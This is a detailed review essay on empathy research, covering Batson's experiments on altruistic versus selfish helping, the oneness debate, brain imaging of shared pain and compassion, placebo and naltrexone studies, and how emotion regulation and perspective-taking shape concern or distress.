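To test whether concerned people help because they fear what others will think, Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) gave female students notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student hoping to find a friend. Some participants believed that both Janet and the experimenter would know if they declined to meet her. Others answered in sealed envelopes and believed that Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. Participants who felt more concern for Janet offered her more time, even when they thought nobody would know.

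Guilt is harder to remove, because a person who declines in secret still knows that they declined. Batson and colleagues (1988) therefore supplied excuses in three studies:

- Participants who could pledge time to a young woman in need saw that either five or two of the seven people asked before them had agreed. A low number made it easier to justify refusing.
- Others could work on a task that earned them tickets for a $30 raffle or on one that reduced the number of shocks another student would receive. Some heard that most people preferred the kind of material used in the raffle task, so they could choose it without seeming selfish.
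- Others could take a student's remaining shocks only if they first passed a test. When most people failed the test, a participant could volunteer, do badly on purpose and escape both the shocks and the blame.

In the pledge study, the excuse reduced helping only among people who felt little concern. On the test, people with little concern did worse when they believed the standard was hard to meet, as one would expect if some were not trying. People with more concern did better when they believed it was hard. This result is the most telling because an offer to help can be insincere, whereas a high score on a difficult test takes effort, and these participants made that effort even though failing would have been easy to excuse.

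If people helped for praise or pride, they would have to do the helping themselves to get either. In another 1988 study, participants expected to be able to spare someone electric shocks without sacrificing anything, and then some lost the opportunity by chance. Concerned participants felt better whenever the victim escaped the shocks, even if they had lost the chance to help.

In a further study, Batson's team looked for signs of what people were thinking about while deciding whether to help a young woman who had lost her parents and was struggling to keep her younger siblings. Participants named the ink colour of printed words, which takes longer when a word relates to something they are thinking about. Among those who felt more concern, participants who helped tended to respond more slowly to words about the woman, such as "loss" and "adopt", but not to words about praise or guilt.

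These results do not rule out a selfish motive that only the victim's relief can satisfy. Kyle Smith, Jack Keating and Ezra Stotland proposed one in 1989, arguing that concerned people help to share the victim's joy at getting better. People could feel this joy no matter who did the helping, but only if they learned that the victim had improved. Concerned people should therefore lose interest in helping if they will never hear the outcome. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis (1991)* describes three experiments on this idea. In one, only some participants expected to hear about the young woman's progress if they helped her. In the other two, participants chose whether to receive an update on a needy person's condition. The results did not support the joy explanation.

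Robert Cialdini and his colleagues thought that the sadness mixed with concern might explain why concerned people help. If so, anything else that improves their mood should work just as well as helping. In 1989 Batson's group tested this by leading some participants to expect that their mood would soon improve anyway, but concerned participants still helped.

In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues acknowledged the strength of this record but objected to the strategy behind it. Batson's team had ruled out blame as an explanation in one situation, guilt in another and sadness in a third. People might have different selfish motives in different situations, so ruling out sadness in one experiment does not rule it out in the others. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have refuted all selfish explanations. But anyone who proposes several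 selfish motives instead has to explain why concerned people always have one that fits the situation, and why it is so rarely the wish to leave.

### Does the helper see the other person as part of themselves?

Cialdini and colleagues offered a single alternative explanation that might cover all the experiments. When people are close to someone or take their perspective, they may come to see part of themselves in that person, a feeling the researchers called "oneness". Helping the other person would then partly be helping oneself, and concern may be only an emotional signal of oneness.

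In their first study, 90 students described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and then imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose how much help to offer, from nothing or an apartment guide to a rent-free home, and rated their concern, distress and sadness. To measure oneness, the researchers asked them to pick one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles and to rate how much they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person.

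The offer of help correlated .45 with concern and .76 with oneness. When the analysis included both, concern no longer predicted helping. Oneness accounted for 30% of the differences in helping that the other variables did not explain, and concern for less than 1%. The pattern was similar when students imagined taking care of orphaned children and when the need was trivial (someone looking for a phone).

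The main weakness is that the students imagined a person in trouble and said what they would do, but didn't actually help anyone. The measure of oneness is also nearly a measure of how well the student knew the person. Average oneness rose from 1.52 for near strangers to 4.57 for relatives, on a seven-point scale, while concern rose only from 3.04 to 4.50. Students had many reasons to offer a home to a sibling but not to a near stranger, including trust, family duty and the expectation of a favour in return. All of these can affect how a student answers a question about overlapping circles, even if the student doesn't feel that their identity has merged with the other person's.

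It is also unclear that oneness would make helping selfish. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she will be the 70-year-old who gets the money. Choosing two overlapping circles to represent herself and a friend does not mean she believes they are one person in this sense. Cialdini and colleagues acknowledge this when they explain that someone who feels at one with another person won't feel a sharp pain when the other stubs a toe. The pain is then the other person's, so wanting it to stop looks like wanting something for someone else.

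Cialdini's group also appealed to evolution, since helping a relative can spread the helper's own genes. That may explain why people are motivated to help relatives, but it doesn't show what they want when they help. A parent can want a child to be well for the child's own sake, even if that desire evolved because parents who had it left more descendants.

Batson and colleagues replied in 1997 with two experiments designed to avoid what they saw as flaws in Cialdini's method, and found that concern clearly contributed to helping. In *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping*, Maner, Luce and colleagues used Batson's technique of asking people to take the sufferer's perspective. After adjusting for a range of non-altruistic motives, they concluded that there was still no evidence for altruism.

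### A larger sample

Most of these experiments used few participants, and since the 2010s many psychologists have found that results from small samples fail to hold up. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) therefore ran a preregistered online study with 680 people, setting out their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They tested whether telling people to take another person's perspective changes their concern, and whether concern predicts the support they then offer to someone in need. They did not vary how easily participants could escape, so the study is not a replication of the Elaine experiment.

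Participants who felt more concern gave the person in need better support, even after the researchers controlled for self-focused emotions and how much participants felt they overlapped with the person. This is stronger evidence against the oneness account than the 1997 exchange, because the sample was much larger and participants actually offered support to someone. However, the researchers did not directly manipulate concern, and participants who felt more of it might have been better at giving support for other reasons.

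In the study, asking people to imagine the sufferer's feelings did little or nothing to raise their concern compared with giving them no instructions, but asking them to remain objective lowered it. In older experiments that compared the two instructions, such as Toi and Batson's, the group with "high" concern may therefore have been responding much as people ordinarily do. If so, the difference in helping came mainly from the other group holding back their concern.

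### Other goals that would keep people from leaving

Leaving is a poor substitute for helping for people who mainly feel concern, at least when helping is only moderately unpleasant, but it is often a good one for people who mainly feel distress. The escape experiments support this difference fairly well, and it is strong evidence against the idea that concerned people only want to get away from an unpleasant sight. It does not show that their ultimate goal is the other person's welfare, because leaving would also fail to satisfy several other goals.

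Fear of divine punishment is one possible explanation. Sealed envelopes kept Janet and the experimenter from knowing who had refused, but a participant who believed in an all-knowing God would still have felt observed. If such people also think that God expects more of them when they feel concern, they will help in every condition where Batson predicts they will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Batson's group has not tested this explanation.

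A person might also help to live up to a principle or follow a norm. Someone who believes that people ought to help those in pain can't live up to that belief by leaving. This motive is neither selfish nor altruistic in Batson's sense, since the ultimate goal is to do what one ought. Batson wrote in 2011 that there was no clear evidence for or against such motives. The escape design could detect them only if it included situations in which following the norm and relieving the sufferer require different actions.

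Some helping may not aim at an ultimate goal. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett argued in 2015 that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping brought rewards in the past, or through an innate tendency that was useful to their ancestors. A habitual helper might take Elaine's place without working out what it would achieve, even if the old rewards were no longer available.

Reward could also have shaped the goals themselves. In 2019, Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz distinguished what a person wants from how they came to want it. A child praised for comforting others may grow up to want others to feel better for its own sake. Piccinini and Schulz call this a non-classical form of altruism, because the person desires another's welfare but acquired that desire by benefiting from it. The escape design can't distinguish such a desire from an innate one, because either would give a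 person a reason to stay.

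## Brain activity during shared pain, distress and concern

In the experiments on helping, researchers inferred people's motives from their choices. With brain imaging, they can look for a difference between distress and concern before people act on what they feel.

Most of this research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in the oxygen content of blood. When neurons in a region become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds and the signal rises. The scanner divides the brain into cubes a few millimetres across, each containing a very large number of neurons. Researchers compare the signal in each cube between two conditions, such as watching someone who is in pain and watching someone who is not.

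A stronger signal means that a region responds to something about the first condition. Researchers can't tell from the signal alone which emotion the person felt, because most regions take part in many mental processes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a region becomes active in 80% of tasks in which people share someone's pain and in 30% of other tasks. A researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a new task makes people share pain, and then finds the region active. The chance rises only to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%. If the region were active in just 2% of other tasks, the chance would rise to 82%. Activity is better evidence of an emotion when the region is more selective, but the regions that matter most for empathy are not very selective.

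### Which regions respond to another person's pain

Singer's early experiments compared brain activity when participants received a painful stimulus to the hand with activity when they only knew that someone outside the scanner was in pain. Both situations activated the anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, and the anterior midcingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface between the two hemispheres. The somatosensory areas, which register touch and where on the body something hurts, responded only to the participant's own pain. Singer concludes that observers share the emotional part of pain but not its sensory part. Studies of disgust, taste and touch also found overlaps between firsthand and observed experience, each in a different circuit, so she argues that the brain has no single empathy area.

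Later studies confirmed the two main regions. *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* is a meta-analysis that pools the locations of peak activity reported by many experiments and looks for places where they cluster more tightly than expected by chance. It lists 36 such clusters, the largest of them in the anterior insula on both sides, the neighbouring inferior frontal gyrus and the midcingulate cortex. Smaller clusters appeared in the amygdala, the midbrain and the primary somatosensory cortex.

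The somatosensory cluster doesn't fit Singer's conclusion that observers don't share the sensory part of pain. One likely reason is that many experiments show pictures of injured hands or feet, which draw attention to where it hurts, whereas Singer's participants only knew that someone was in pain.

### Shared pain or general salience

Another explanation for the overlap between felt and observed pain is that both are salient, meaning that they demand attention, and the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex respond to many salient events. The clusters in the meta-analysis come from pooled studies of empathy for pain and for other states, so the regions can't be specific to pain. An earlier meta-analysis, *Structural basis of empathy and the domain general region in the anterior insular cortex*, covered experiments on physical pain, empathy for pain and emotion in general, and identified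 a part of the anterior insula that is involved in all three.

*Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* also raises the possibility that activity in the cingulate and in areas that control movement partly reflects the brain preparing to respond to an urgent situation. If so, a bystander's midcingulate cortex could be active because they are about to catch a falling child, whether or not they feel anything like the child's fear.

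Pattern classifiers provide a stricter test than a region's average activity, because two experiences can activate the same region equally and still produce different patterns within it. A classifier learns how much weight to give the activity in each of thousands of small cubes of the brain scan so that the weighted total predicts, for example, how much pain a person is in.

*Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* describes two classifiers of brain scans, one trained on people's responses to their own pain and the other on their responses to other people's pain. When tested on people whose scans were not used in training, each classifier distinguished high from low pain perfectly for the kind of pain it was trained on, but did no better than chance on the other kind.

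That counts against a simple version of the shared-pain account, in which seeing an injury produces a weaker version of the pattern for being injured. It counts equally against the idea that both patterns reflect only salience. Severe pain is more salient than mild pain whether it is one's own or someone else's, so a classifier that detected salience should have worked on both. The two patterns could still share a small component, because a classifier relies on whatever best separates its training examples. A hot probe on the skin and the sight of someone else's wound differ in many ways unrelated to suffering, and a classifier may use those differences and give little weight to what the two have in common.

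Evidence other than brain imaging suggests that feeling pain and seeing it in others have something in common. *The Anatomy of Suffering* cites findings that people born unable to feel pain respond less to other people's pain, and that watching someone in pain can cause or intensify outward signs of pain in the observer. The first finding might reflect learning, since people who have never felt pain have less experience to draw on when they see someone wince.

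### Placebo painkillers

If empathy for pain uses the same brain processes as felt pain, then reducing one should reduce the other. Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and their colleagues at the University of Vienna tested this in 2015 with placebo analgesia, the pain relief people get from an inactive pill they believe is a painkiller. Participants who felt less pain after the pill also reported less empathy for another person who seemed to be receiving painful shocks. The Association for Psychological Science's *‘I Feel Your Pain’* reports that activity in the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex was lower during both felt pain and empathy for pain. In a second experiment, some participants also took naltrexone, which blocks the receptors for the body's own opioids, and their ratings of both kinds of pain returned nearly to normal.

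These experiments are better evidence than overlapping brain activity because the researchers changed one thing and measured its effect on another. However, they also changed what participants believed. Someone who thinks they have taken a strong painkiller may expect to be less bothered by everything in the session, including shocks given to another person.

To remove that belief, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, and told them that both pills were contrast agents for the scan (*Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*). Participants received electric shocks and saw the face of a second person who was supposedly receiving shocks too. They rated how painful their own shocks were, how painful the other person's seemed, and how unpleasant it felt when the other person got one. Because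 naltrexone blocks the body's natural pain relief, the researchers predicted that it would raise all three ratings.

The ratings fell on naltrexone instead of rising. Participants rated their own shocks as less painful (a fall of 0.43 standard deviations) and the other person's shocks as less unpleasant to witness (0.36). Their estimates of the other person's pain fell by 0.21, which could easily be due to chance. In a separate cold-water test, the drug had no detectable effect on how soon people felt pain or how long they could stand it. A technical fault made the scans of the empathy task unusable, so the experiment has no brain results.

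Braunstein and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that felt pain and empathic unpleasantness changed in the same direction, though not the predicted one. In an exploratory analysis, the change in people's own pain accounted for the change in their empathy ratings. That is consistent with a shared opioid mechanism, but also with a simpler explanation. The participants had felt the shocks themselves, so if their own hurt less, they had less reason to be upset when someone else received one. In that case, though, their estimates of the other person's pain should have fallen most clearly, and they did not. With 35 participants and effects this small, the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

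Braunstein and colleagues also acknowledge that the earlier placebo studies all come from their own laboratory and still need independent replication, although another group found a similar effect with the real painkiller acetaminophen. Results with other methods vary:

- Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, showed people in Beijing pictures of others in pain. The placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula, a more sensory region than the anterior insula, but the team scanned only people who had already responded to the placebo in a screening test.
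- In *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia*, which used electrical recordings from the scalp, a placebo lowered people's own pain. It slightly reduced how unpleasant they found other people's pain but not how painful they judged it to be.
- The Vienna group itself, in Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, found no effect specific to the somatosensory part of empathy when the pain appeared in lifelike pictures.

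In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022), the same researchers then gave 45 people with placebo analgesia and 45 controls the chance to reduce another person's pain through physical effort. Those with placebo analgesia put in less effort and chose to help less often at the lowest level of help on offer. Across both groups, people who found the other person's pain more unpleasant helped more.

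The researchers attribute the drop in helping to reduced unpleasantness, but this time the two groups' empathy ratings did not differ reliably, so that part of the explanation is weak. The association between unpleasantness and helping is more convincing and fits Batson's account of distress. However, these findings do not separate distress from concern, because "unpleasant" could describe either one.

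### Brain patterns that predict care and distress

Ashar (2017), in *Empathic Care and Distress*, addressed that problem by asking whether empathic distress and "empathic care" have different patterns of brain activity. The researchers define empathic care as a warm desire to affiliate, which is close to compassion. They scanned 66 adults who were listening to true stories about people who had suffered. There were 24 stories, according to a press release reposted by TherapyToronto. Participants then heard the stories again outside the scanner and rated each feeling from moment to moment.

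The team then trained two classifiers, which they call markers, to predict the intensity of each feeling from activity across the brain. When they applied the markers to people left out of the training, the predictions correlated with those people's own ratings at .59 and .63. The predictions therefore accounted for about 35% and 40% of the variation in the ratings, which is a lot for an emotion predicted in new people. First author Yoni Ashar told Medical News Today that what triggers care or distress depends partly on the person, but that people feeling the same emotion use similar brain systems.

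Ashar's team found that care was more closely tied than distress to activity in the nucleus accumbens and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which also respond to rewards. Distress was more closely tied to activity in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, and the somatosensory cortex. Most accounts of shared pain would have placed distress in the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex instead.

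The premotor result may arise because listeners simulate what the sufferer's body is going through, which would make distress an intense form of shared affect. They may also be preparing to help or pull away. Or the passages that distressed them most may have described more bodily harm, and people who hear about a crushed leg are likely to imagine a leg whether or not they feel distressed. Testing the markers on new listeners guards against patterns peculiar to one person's brain, but much less against patterns peculiar to these stories.

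To see what else the markers might be detecting, the researchers also compared them with eight other feelings, using reports from 200 people who were not scanned. The distress marker was specific to negative emotion. The care marker went with a mixture of positive and negative feelings, which Medical News Today describes as a blend of warmth and distress. Care for a suffering person may thus include some distress instead of replacing it. This fits with Singer, who includes sorrow among the feelings of compassion, and it makes the very high correlation between concern and distress in the ratings that Fabi and colleagues collected less surprising.

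Participants could also give money to charity after hearing about each person, and a stronger response on either marker predicted a larger donation. Distress could still be mainly a motive to escape, even though such a motive might be expected to reduce donations, because participants had already heard the story when they were asked to donate and had no obvious way to escape it. Under those conditions, Batson would expect distress to promote helping, or at least not to prevent it. The distress marker may also have predicted donations only because stories that distress people tend to make them care as well. The experiment doesn't show whether distressed participants would have stopped listening if they could.

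*Empathic concern drives costly altruism* describes a similar mixture. In this fMRI experiment, participants made a choice that determined how much pain another person suffered, then had to watch the result. Watching activated the anterior insula and the cingulate cortex. Participants who scored higher on Davis's concern scale sacrificed more for the other person. High scores on his personal distress scale did not predict greater sacrifice, although the distress participants felt in the situation did. This difference makes sense if the personal distress scale mostly measures panic in emergencies, as its items suggest.

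### What studies of compassion have in common

A meta-analysis of 16 fMRI studies of compassion makes a clean separation harder to defend. Seven areas were consistently active across the studies, with the strongest peaks in the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex, the inferior frontal gyrus and the periaqueductal grey, a part of the midbrain involved in pain and defence. Three of these four are also in or right beside the largest clusters found in studies of empathy. The orbitofrontal cortex, one of the regions Ashar's team linked to care, was not consistently active, and neither was the amygdala.

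Sixteen studies are few for this method, which can easily miss a region that is active in only some of them. The studies also induced compassion in different ways. Some asked participants to adopt a compassionate attitude deliberately, others showed them suffering and let them respond, and others varied who was suffering. Few used loving-kindness meditation, in which people practise feeling warmth towards others, and the researchers suggest that this may be why the orbitofrontal cortex was missing from the results. Training studies don't settle the question. *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* found that the orbitofrontal response rose relative to one control group but not the other.

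The overlap with empathy also comes partly from the design of the experiments. To evoke compassion, researchers usually show people someone suffering and compare their brain activity with their response to a neutral scene. The suffering person is more salient, more upsetting and more deserving of concern, so the comparison captures all three differences at once. Insula activity in a compassion study may therefore come from shared pain that led to participants' concern or accompanied it. Ashar's approach is better in this respect because it tracks two feelings through the same stories.

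Studies of brain structure, which measure grey matter volume instead of activity, have not produced consistent results either. In *The neurostructural bases of empathy* (2025), people who scored higher on Davis's personal distress scale had more grey matter in the right amygdala, the ventral insula and nearby areas. *Neurological mechanisms of empathy for distress*, an editorial on this and related work, adds that concern was linked to different regions, including the medial precuneus at the back of the brain. But *Brain Structural and Functional Substrates of Personal Distress in Empathy* (Luo, Zhong and colleagues, 2018), which used a similar method with 53 students, linked high personal distress to less grey matter in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex, far from the amygdala. Correlations between questionnaire scores and brain volume found in samples that small often fail to replicate.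 Even a reliable difference in volume would reveal little about what the region does when someone is upset.

### Separate regions, separate patterns and separate causes

Singer holds that compassion relies on a different neural circuit from empathy. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a 2026 review, more cautiously describes the circuits for empathic processes as "partially dissociable yet dynamically interacting".

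The evidence is against the idea that distress uses one set of brain regions and compassion another. The anterior insula and cingulate cortex respond in studies of both. Each of the regions Ashar identified was only more strongly associated with one feeling than with the other, and the meta-analysis did not confirm the most distinctive of them. fMRI is too coarse to show whether the two feelings are separate at a finer scale. Neighboring groups of neurons in the insula could respond separately to distress and concern, and the scanner would still register a single active region.

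The evidence for different patterns is considerably better. Two brain markers trained on the same people hearing the same stories predicted distress and care in new people, and the markers related differently to other emotions. This makes it unlikely that "distress" and "care" are two labels for one state of arousal. But it doesn't establish that they depend on separate systems, because a single circuit can produce many patterns. Classifiers can also distinguish looking at a house from looking at a chair, which nobody would assign to separate systems.

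To show that distress and compassion have separate causes, researchers would need to change one without changing the other, and ideally the reverse. A drug might, for instance, make a sufferer's cries easier to bear while leaving the listener just as concerned and willing to help. The placebo studies come closest to this test, although they measured unpleasantness but not concern. In the one that offered a chance to help, participants whose pain the placebo had dulled helped less. This fits the idea that sharing pain, or being upset by it, normally supplies some of the motive for relieving it.

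## How shared feeling turns into concern or distress

Sharing someone's pain may motivate an observer to relieve it or to withdraw. Researchers have proposed four steps that could explain the difference. The observer feels something at the sight of suffering, attributes the feeling to themselves or to the sufferer, regulates its strength, and focuses on one of the two people. No single theory sets out all four steps in this form. Singer puts most weight on attribution, Eisenberg on regulation and Batson on attention. The steps probably overlap in time, since looking away from a wound both shifts attention and helps regulate emotion.

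### Evoking a feeling

People share feelings from the start of life. Zaki (2016) cites studies in which babies in their first week became distressed when they heard another baby cry, but not when they heard a recording of their own cries, so they weren't just reacting to an unpleasant noise. But a newborn has little ability to calm itself and no way to help, so at this age the feeling can only lead to more crying.

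People who feel little or nothing when they see suffering avoid empathic distress, but they are rarely calm and caring. In *Psychopathy to Altruism*, Sonne and Gash (2018) describe emotional processing as profoundly muted in callous psychopaths and enhanced in people who take extreme measures to help others. Psychopathy involves much more than weak sharing of others' feelings, so the comparison doesn't establish causation. But it does make it unlikely that the people who feel least are the best helpers.

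### Attributing the feeling to oneself or to the other person

People can misattribute feelings in two ways. In egocentric bias, one's own feeling distorts one's judgement of another person's. *How Much of Me Do I See in Other Minds?* gives the example of someone thrilled to be crossing a rope bridge, who may underestimate how frightened their companion is. In altercentric bias, the other person's feeling distorts one's judgement of one's own. Singer's explanation of empathic distress, that the other's suffering becomes one's own burden, concerns altercentric bias, but the best-known experiments on the brain mechanism measured egocentric bias.

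Giorgia Silani and colleagues published those experiments in 2013. Pairs of women sat back to back while experimenters stroked each woman's hand for three seconds with a pleasant or unpleasant material. Each woman saw pictures of what she and the other woman were supposedly touching, such as a slug. She then rated how pleasant the experience was for herself or for the other woman, from −10 to +10. Among 72 women, ratings of the other's feelings were 0.62 points less intense when the two women's experiences were opposite than when they were similar. Ratings of their own feelings shifted by only 0.17 points. The difference between these two shifts, 0.45 points, is the egocentric bias.

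In two brain-imaging experiments, the right supramarginal gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain's right side, was more active when women judged a feeling opposite to their own. The region could be causing the bias or correcting it, so the researchers disrupted it for a few minutes with magnetic pulses through the scalp. The bias was 1.20 points in the 22 women who received pulses over this region and 0.08 in the 23 who received them over a control site. In a separate experiment, shortening each touch to one second also increased the bias, to 0.80, which fits the idea that people need time to correct their first impression.

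A stricter follow-up did not reproduce the effect of the pulses. In *When differences matter*, Bukowski, Tik and colleagues tested 31 women twice, once after stimulating the supramarginal gyrus and once after stimulating the control site, so differences between groups could not explain the result. They used a different pattern of pulses, which they also expected to impair the region. On a scale from −4 to +4, a conflict between the two people's feelings reduced ratings by 0.07 points after control stimulation and by 0.02 after stimulation of the supramarginal gyrus. The women may have become slightly better at keeping the feelings apart, but the difference could be due to chance.

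Bukowski and colleagues then found that stimulation tended to help women who scored low on a questionnaire about understanding others' feelings and to impair those who scored high (a correlation of .51). They had not predicted this pattern, and a sample of 31 is small for detecting it. Other evidence suggests that the region's connections matter more than its level of activity. The University of Vienna's *New paper on human emotional egocentricity published in Neurobiology of Aging* summarises a 2022 study in which older adults were more egocentric than younger ones. Differences in connectivity between the supramarginal gyrus and the areas that register touch partly accounted for this.

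The supramarginal gyrus probably helps people separate their own feelings from other people's, but how it does so is unsettled. Its relevance to empathic distress is also indirect, because none of these experiments measured whether a woman who mixed up the two feelings became upset or wanted to leave, and stroking a hand with a fake slug causes only mild disgust. Bukowski and colleagues measured both biases and found them about equally large, which gives some support to treating them as one ability.

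### Imagining oneself in the sufferer's place

Experimenters can also tell people whose feelings to imagine. For *Perspective Taking*, Batson, Early and Salvarani (1997) played undergraduates an invented radio interview with a young woman in serious need. They told a third of the students to remain objective, a third to imagine how she felt, and a third to imagine how they themselves would feel in her situation. Both groups told to imagine feelings reported concern, but the students who imagined themselves in her place also reported distress.

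McCullough (2019), in *Empathy*, warns against using the group told to stay objective as a baseline, since that instruction may itself lower concern. This doesn't affect the main result about distress, which comes from comparing the two groups that imagined something.

Lamm, Batson and Decety (2007), in *The Neural Substrate of Human Empathy*, repeated the comparison with videos of faces showing pain. According to *Acute psychosocial stress and emotion regulation skills modulate empathic reactions to pain*, participants felt considerably more concern when they focused on the other person's feelings and more distress when they imagined themselves in that person's position. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* adds that imagining oneself produced more activity in the amygdala, insula and midcingulate cortex. These regions also respond to threat and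 pain.

In the 1997 experiment, imagining oneself in the other person's situation added distress to concern. In the 2007 experiment, it also went with less concern than imagining how the other person felt. This difference matters for behaviour because someone who is both distressed and concerned still has a reason to stay.

Neither experiment created real confusion about whose feeling was whose. A student who imagines losing her own parents while listening to an interview knows that the interview is about somebody else, but she becomes distressed because she is imagining a disaster in her own life. People can therefore become distressed without losing the self-other distinction, which fits Batson's account better than the view that distress requires losing it. Blurring the distinction may still cause distress, particularly in young children or when the shared feeling is overwhelming.

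### Strong emotion and weak regulation

Eisenberg's theory concerns how people regulate a shared feeling once it has begun. In the early 1990s, she and Richard Fabes proposed that people who feel emotions intensely but regulate them poorly become overaroused by another's suffering, and that the feeling grows until they can think of little but their own discomfort. People who feel just as intensely but regulate their emotions well should be the most sympathetic, because they feel enough to care but not so much that they need relief.

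The theory predicts that more intense emotion goes with more sympathy in people who regulate well, but not in people who regulate badly. Eisenberg's team found this pattern in a 1996 study of schoolchildren. Poorly regulated children were low in sympathy however intensely they felt emotions. Among children with moderate or good regulation, those who felt emotions more intensely were more sympathetic.

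This supports half of the theory by showing that strong emotion is compatible with sympathy in children who can manage it. But low sympathy isn't the same as high distress. A poorly regulated child may seem unsympathetic because they are upset, or because they were distracted and didn't notice a classmate crying.

Longitudinal data help show whether regulation comes before sympathy. In 2007, Eisenberg's group reported a study that followed children over several years. Children with better effortful control, the ability to direct attention and hold back impulses, tended to be more sympathetic. But the same upbringing could encourage both traits, and a teacher who likes a well-behaved child may also describe that child as kind. To show that regulation turns distress into concern, researchers would have to improve children's regulation and then see how they respond to someone in need.

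The physiological evidence is less consistent. Vagal tone, a measure of how the nervous system adjusts the heartbeat, is often used as an indirect marker of the capacity to regulate emotion. In the 1996 study, boys with higher vagal tone described themselves as more sympathetic, but girls with higher vagal tone described themselves as less so. The skin-conductance result from the spina bifida film fits the theory better, since women more disposed to feel concern were more aroused. If arousal itself produced distress at the expense of concern, the more aroused women should have been less sympathetic.

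### Reducing the bad feeling or adding a warm one

"Regulation" covers very different strategies. Some weaken the observer's unpleasant feeling, while others leave much of it in place and add affection for the sufferer.

Engen and Singer (2015), in *Compassion-based emotion regulation up-regulates experienced positive affect and associated neural networks*, compared compassion meditation with reappraisal in 15 expert meditators. All of them had spent at least three years in a full-time Buddhist retreat, and they had practised for an average of about 40,000 hours over their lifetimes. In the scanner, they watched clips of 10 to 12 seconds showing people in distress, such as starving children and crying mothers, or people doing everyday things. They responded naturally to some of the distressing clips. During others, they used either reappraisal, thinking of the story as ending better than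 it seemed to, or compassion meditation, generating warmth and care towards the people in the film. After each clip, they rated their positive and negative emotions on separate 600-point scales.

When the meditators responded naturally, distressing clips raised negative emotion by 191 points and lowered positive emotion by 55 compared with neutral clips. Compassion raised positive emotion by 101 points from there, to above its level for neutral clips, and lowered negative emotion by 56. Reappraisal raised positive emotion about half as much, roughly back to its level for neutral clips, but lowered negative emotion more than compassion did.

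Even after the 56-point reduction, meditators practising compassion still felt about 135 points more negative emotion than during neutral clips. In the earlier work that Engen and Singer cite, people with only about a week of compassion practice felt more positive emotion, with no reliable drop in negative emotion. Asking observers only how bad they feel would therefore miss most of what compassion changed.

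Compassion increased activity in the ventral striatum and medial orbitofrontal cortex, which respond to reward and affiliation. Reappraisal relied more on lateral prefrontal areas involved in deliberate control, and it reduced amygdala activity more than compassion did. The reward-related activity during compassion began in the ten seconds before the film, while the meditators were preparing. Engen and Singer conclude that compassion works by generating a positive feeling from within instead of altering the response to the suffering.

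This reading is plausible, but a feeling that begins before anyone appears on the screen can't yet be a response to that person's need. The meditators may direct their warmth at the sufferer once the film starts, or they may be in such a good mood that the film affects them less. Ratings of positive and negative emotion don't distinguish between these possibilities, and Engen and Singer didn't measure concern or helping.

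The comparison also favoured compassion, because the participants had practised it for decades and presumably believed in its value, but had learned the reappraisal task in a short session before the scan. A fairer test would include people equally skilled at both.

Lutz, Brefczynski-Lewis and colleagues (2008), in *Regulation of the Neural Circuitry of Emotion by Compassion Meditation*, had already proposed that compassion meditation makes people respond more strongly to sounds of distress. When they played emotional sounds to novice and expert meditators, the listeners' pupils widened more during meditation than at rest, a sign of greater arousal or attention. Compassion of this kind therefore doesn't numb people, though pupil widening alone doesn't establish that they care.

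Engen and Singer argue that reappraisal risks cutting the observer off from the sufferer. They cite Cameron and Payne (2011), who found that reappraisal can reduce concern and willingness to help, especially when many people are suffering and helping is costly. This risk depends largely on what the observer reinterprets. Someone who tells themselves that a starving child will soon be fed feels better, but no longer sees a reason to feed the child. A nurse who reinterprets a patient's groans as information about the dose also feels better, but still believes that the patient is in pain and has a better idea of what to do.

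The line between reducing bad feelings and adding good ones is also less sharp than the study suggests. Dore (2017) describes positive reappraisal as creating positive meaning from negative experiences. People were more successful at it when their ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in valuing things, was more positively connected with regions including the amygdala and the ventral striatum. For example, someone might reinterpret a dying patient's last week as a chance to keep the patient company, which also produces warmth and a reason to stay in the room.

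### Where attention settles

At the last step, the observer attends mainly to the sufferer or mainly to their own reaction. A nurse can fail at this step by becoming preoccupied with their own wince, even if they know the pain is the patient's and are not especially upset.

The instructions to imagine oneself or the other person can be read as manipulating attention, and they also affect behaviour. In *As you would have them do unto you*, Batson, Lishner and colleagues let participants assign themselves and another person to two tasks, one clearly more attractive. Imagining themselves in the other's place did little to make participants fairer. *Emotion regulation of others’ positive and negative emotions* reports that when participants imagined the other person's feelings, they felt more concern and more of them gave the other person the better task.

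In a second experiment, participants started with a large reward while the other person was due to get nothing, but they could choose a moderate reward for both instead. This time, imagining themselves in the other's place made participants more likely to share. This kind of imagining may help people notice an unfairness they had overlooked, even if it does less to make them want the other person to do well. Nobody in these experiments was in pain, so participants had no distress to escape.

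Focusing on oneself can also lead a willing helper to help badly. A carer who would hate to be bedridden, for example, might work hard to get a patient outdoors when the patient is most bothered by nausea. *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress* cites studies of people caring for relatives with cancer. Carers who imagined how the patient felt gave symptom ratings closer to the patient's own than carers who imagined themselves in the patient's position, though the studies measured accuracy poorly.

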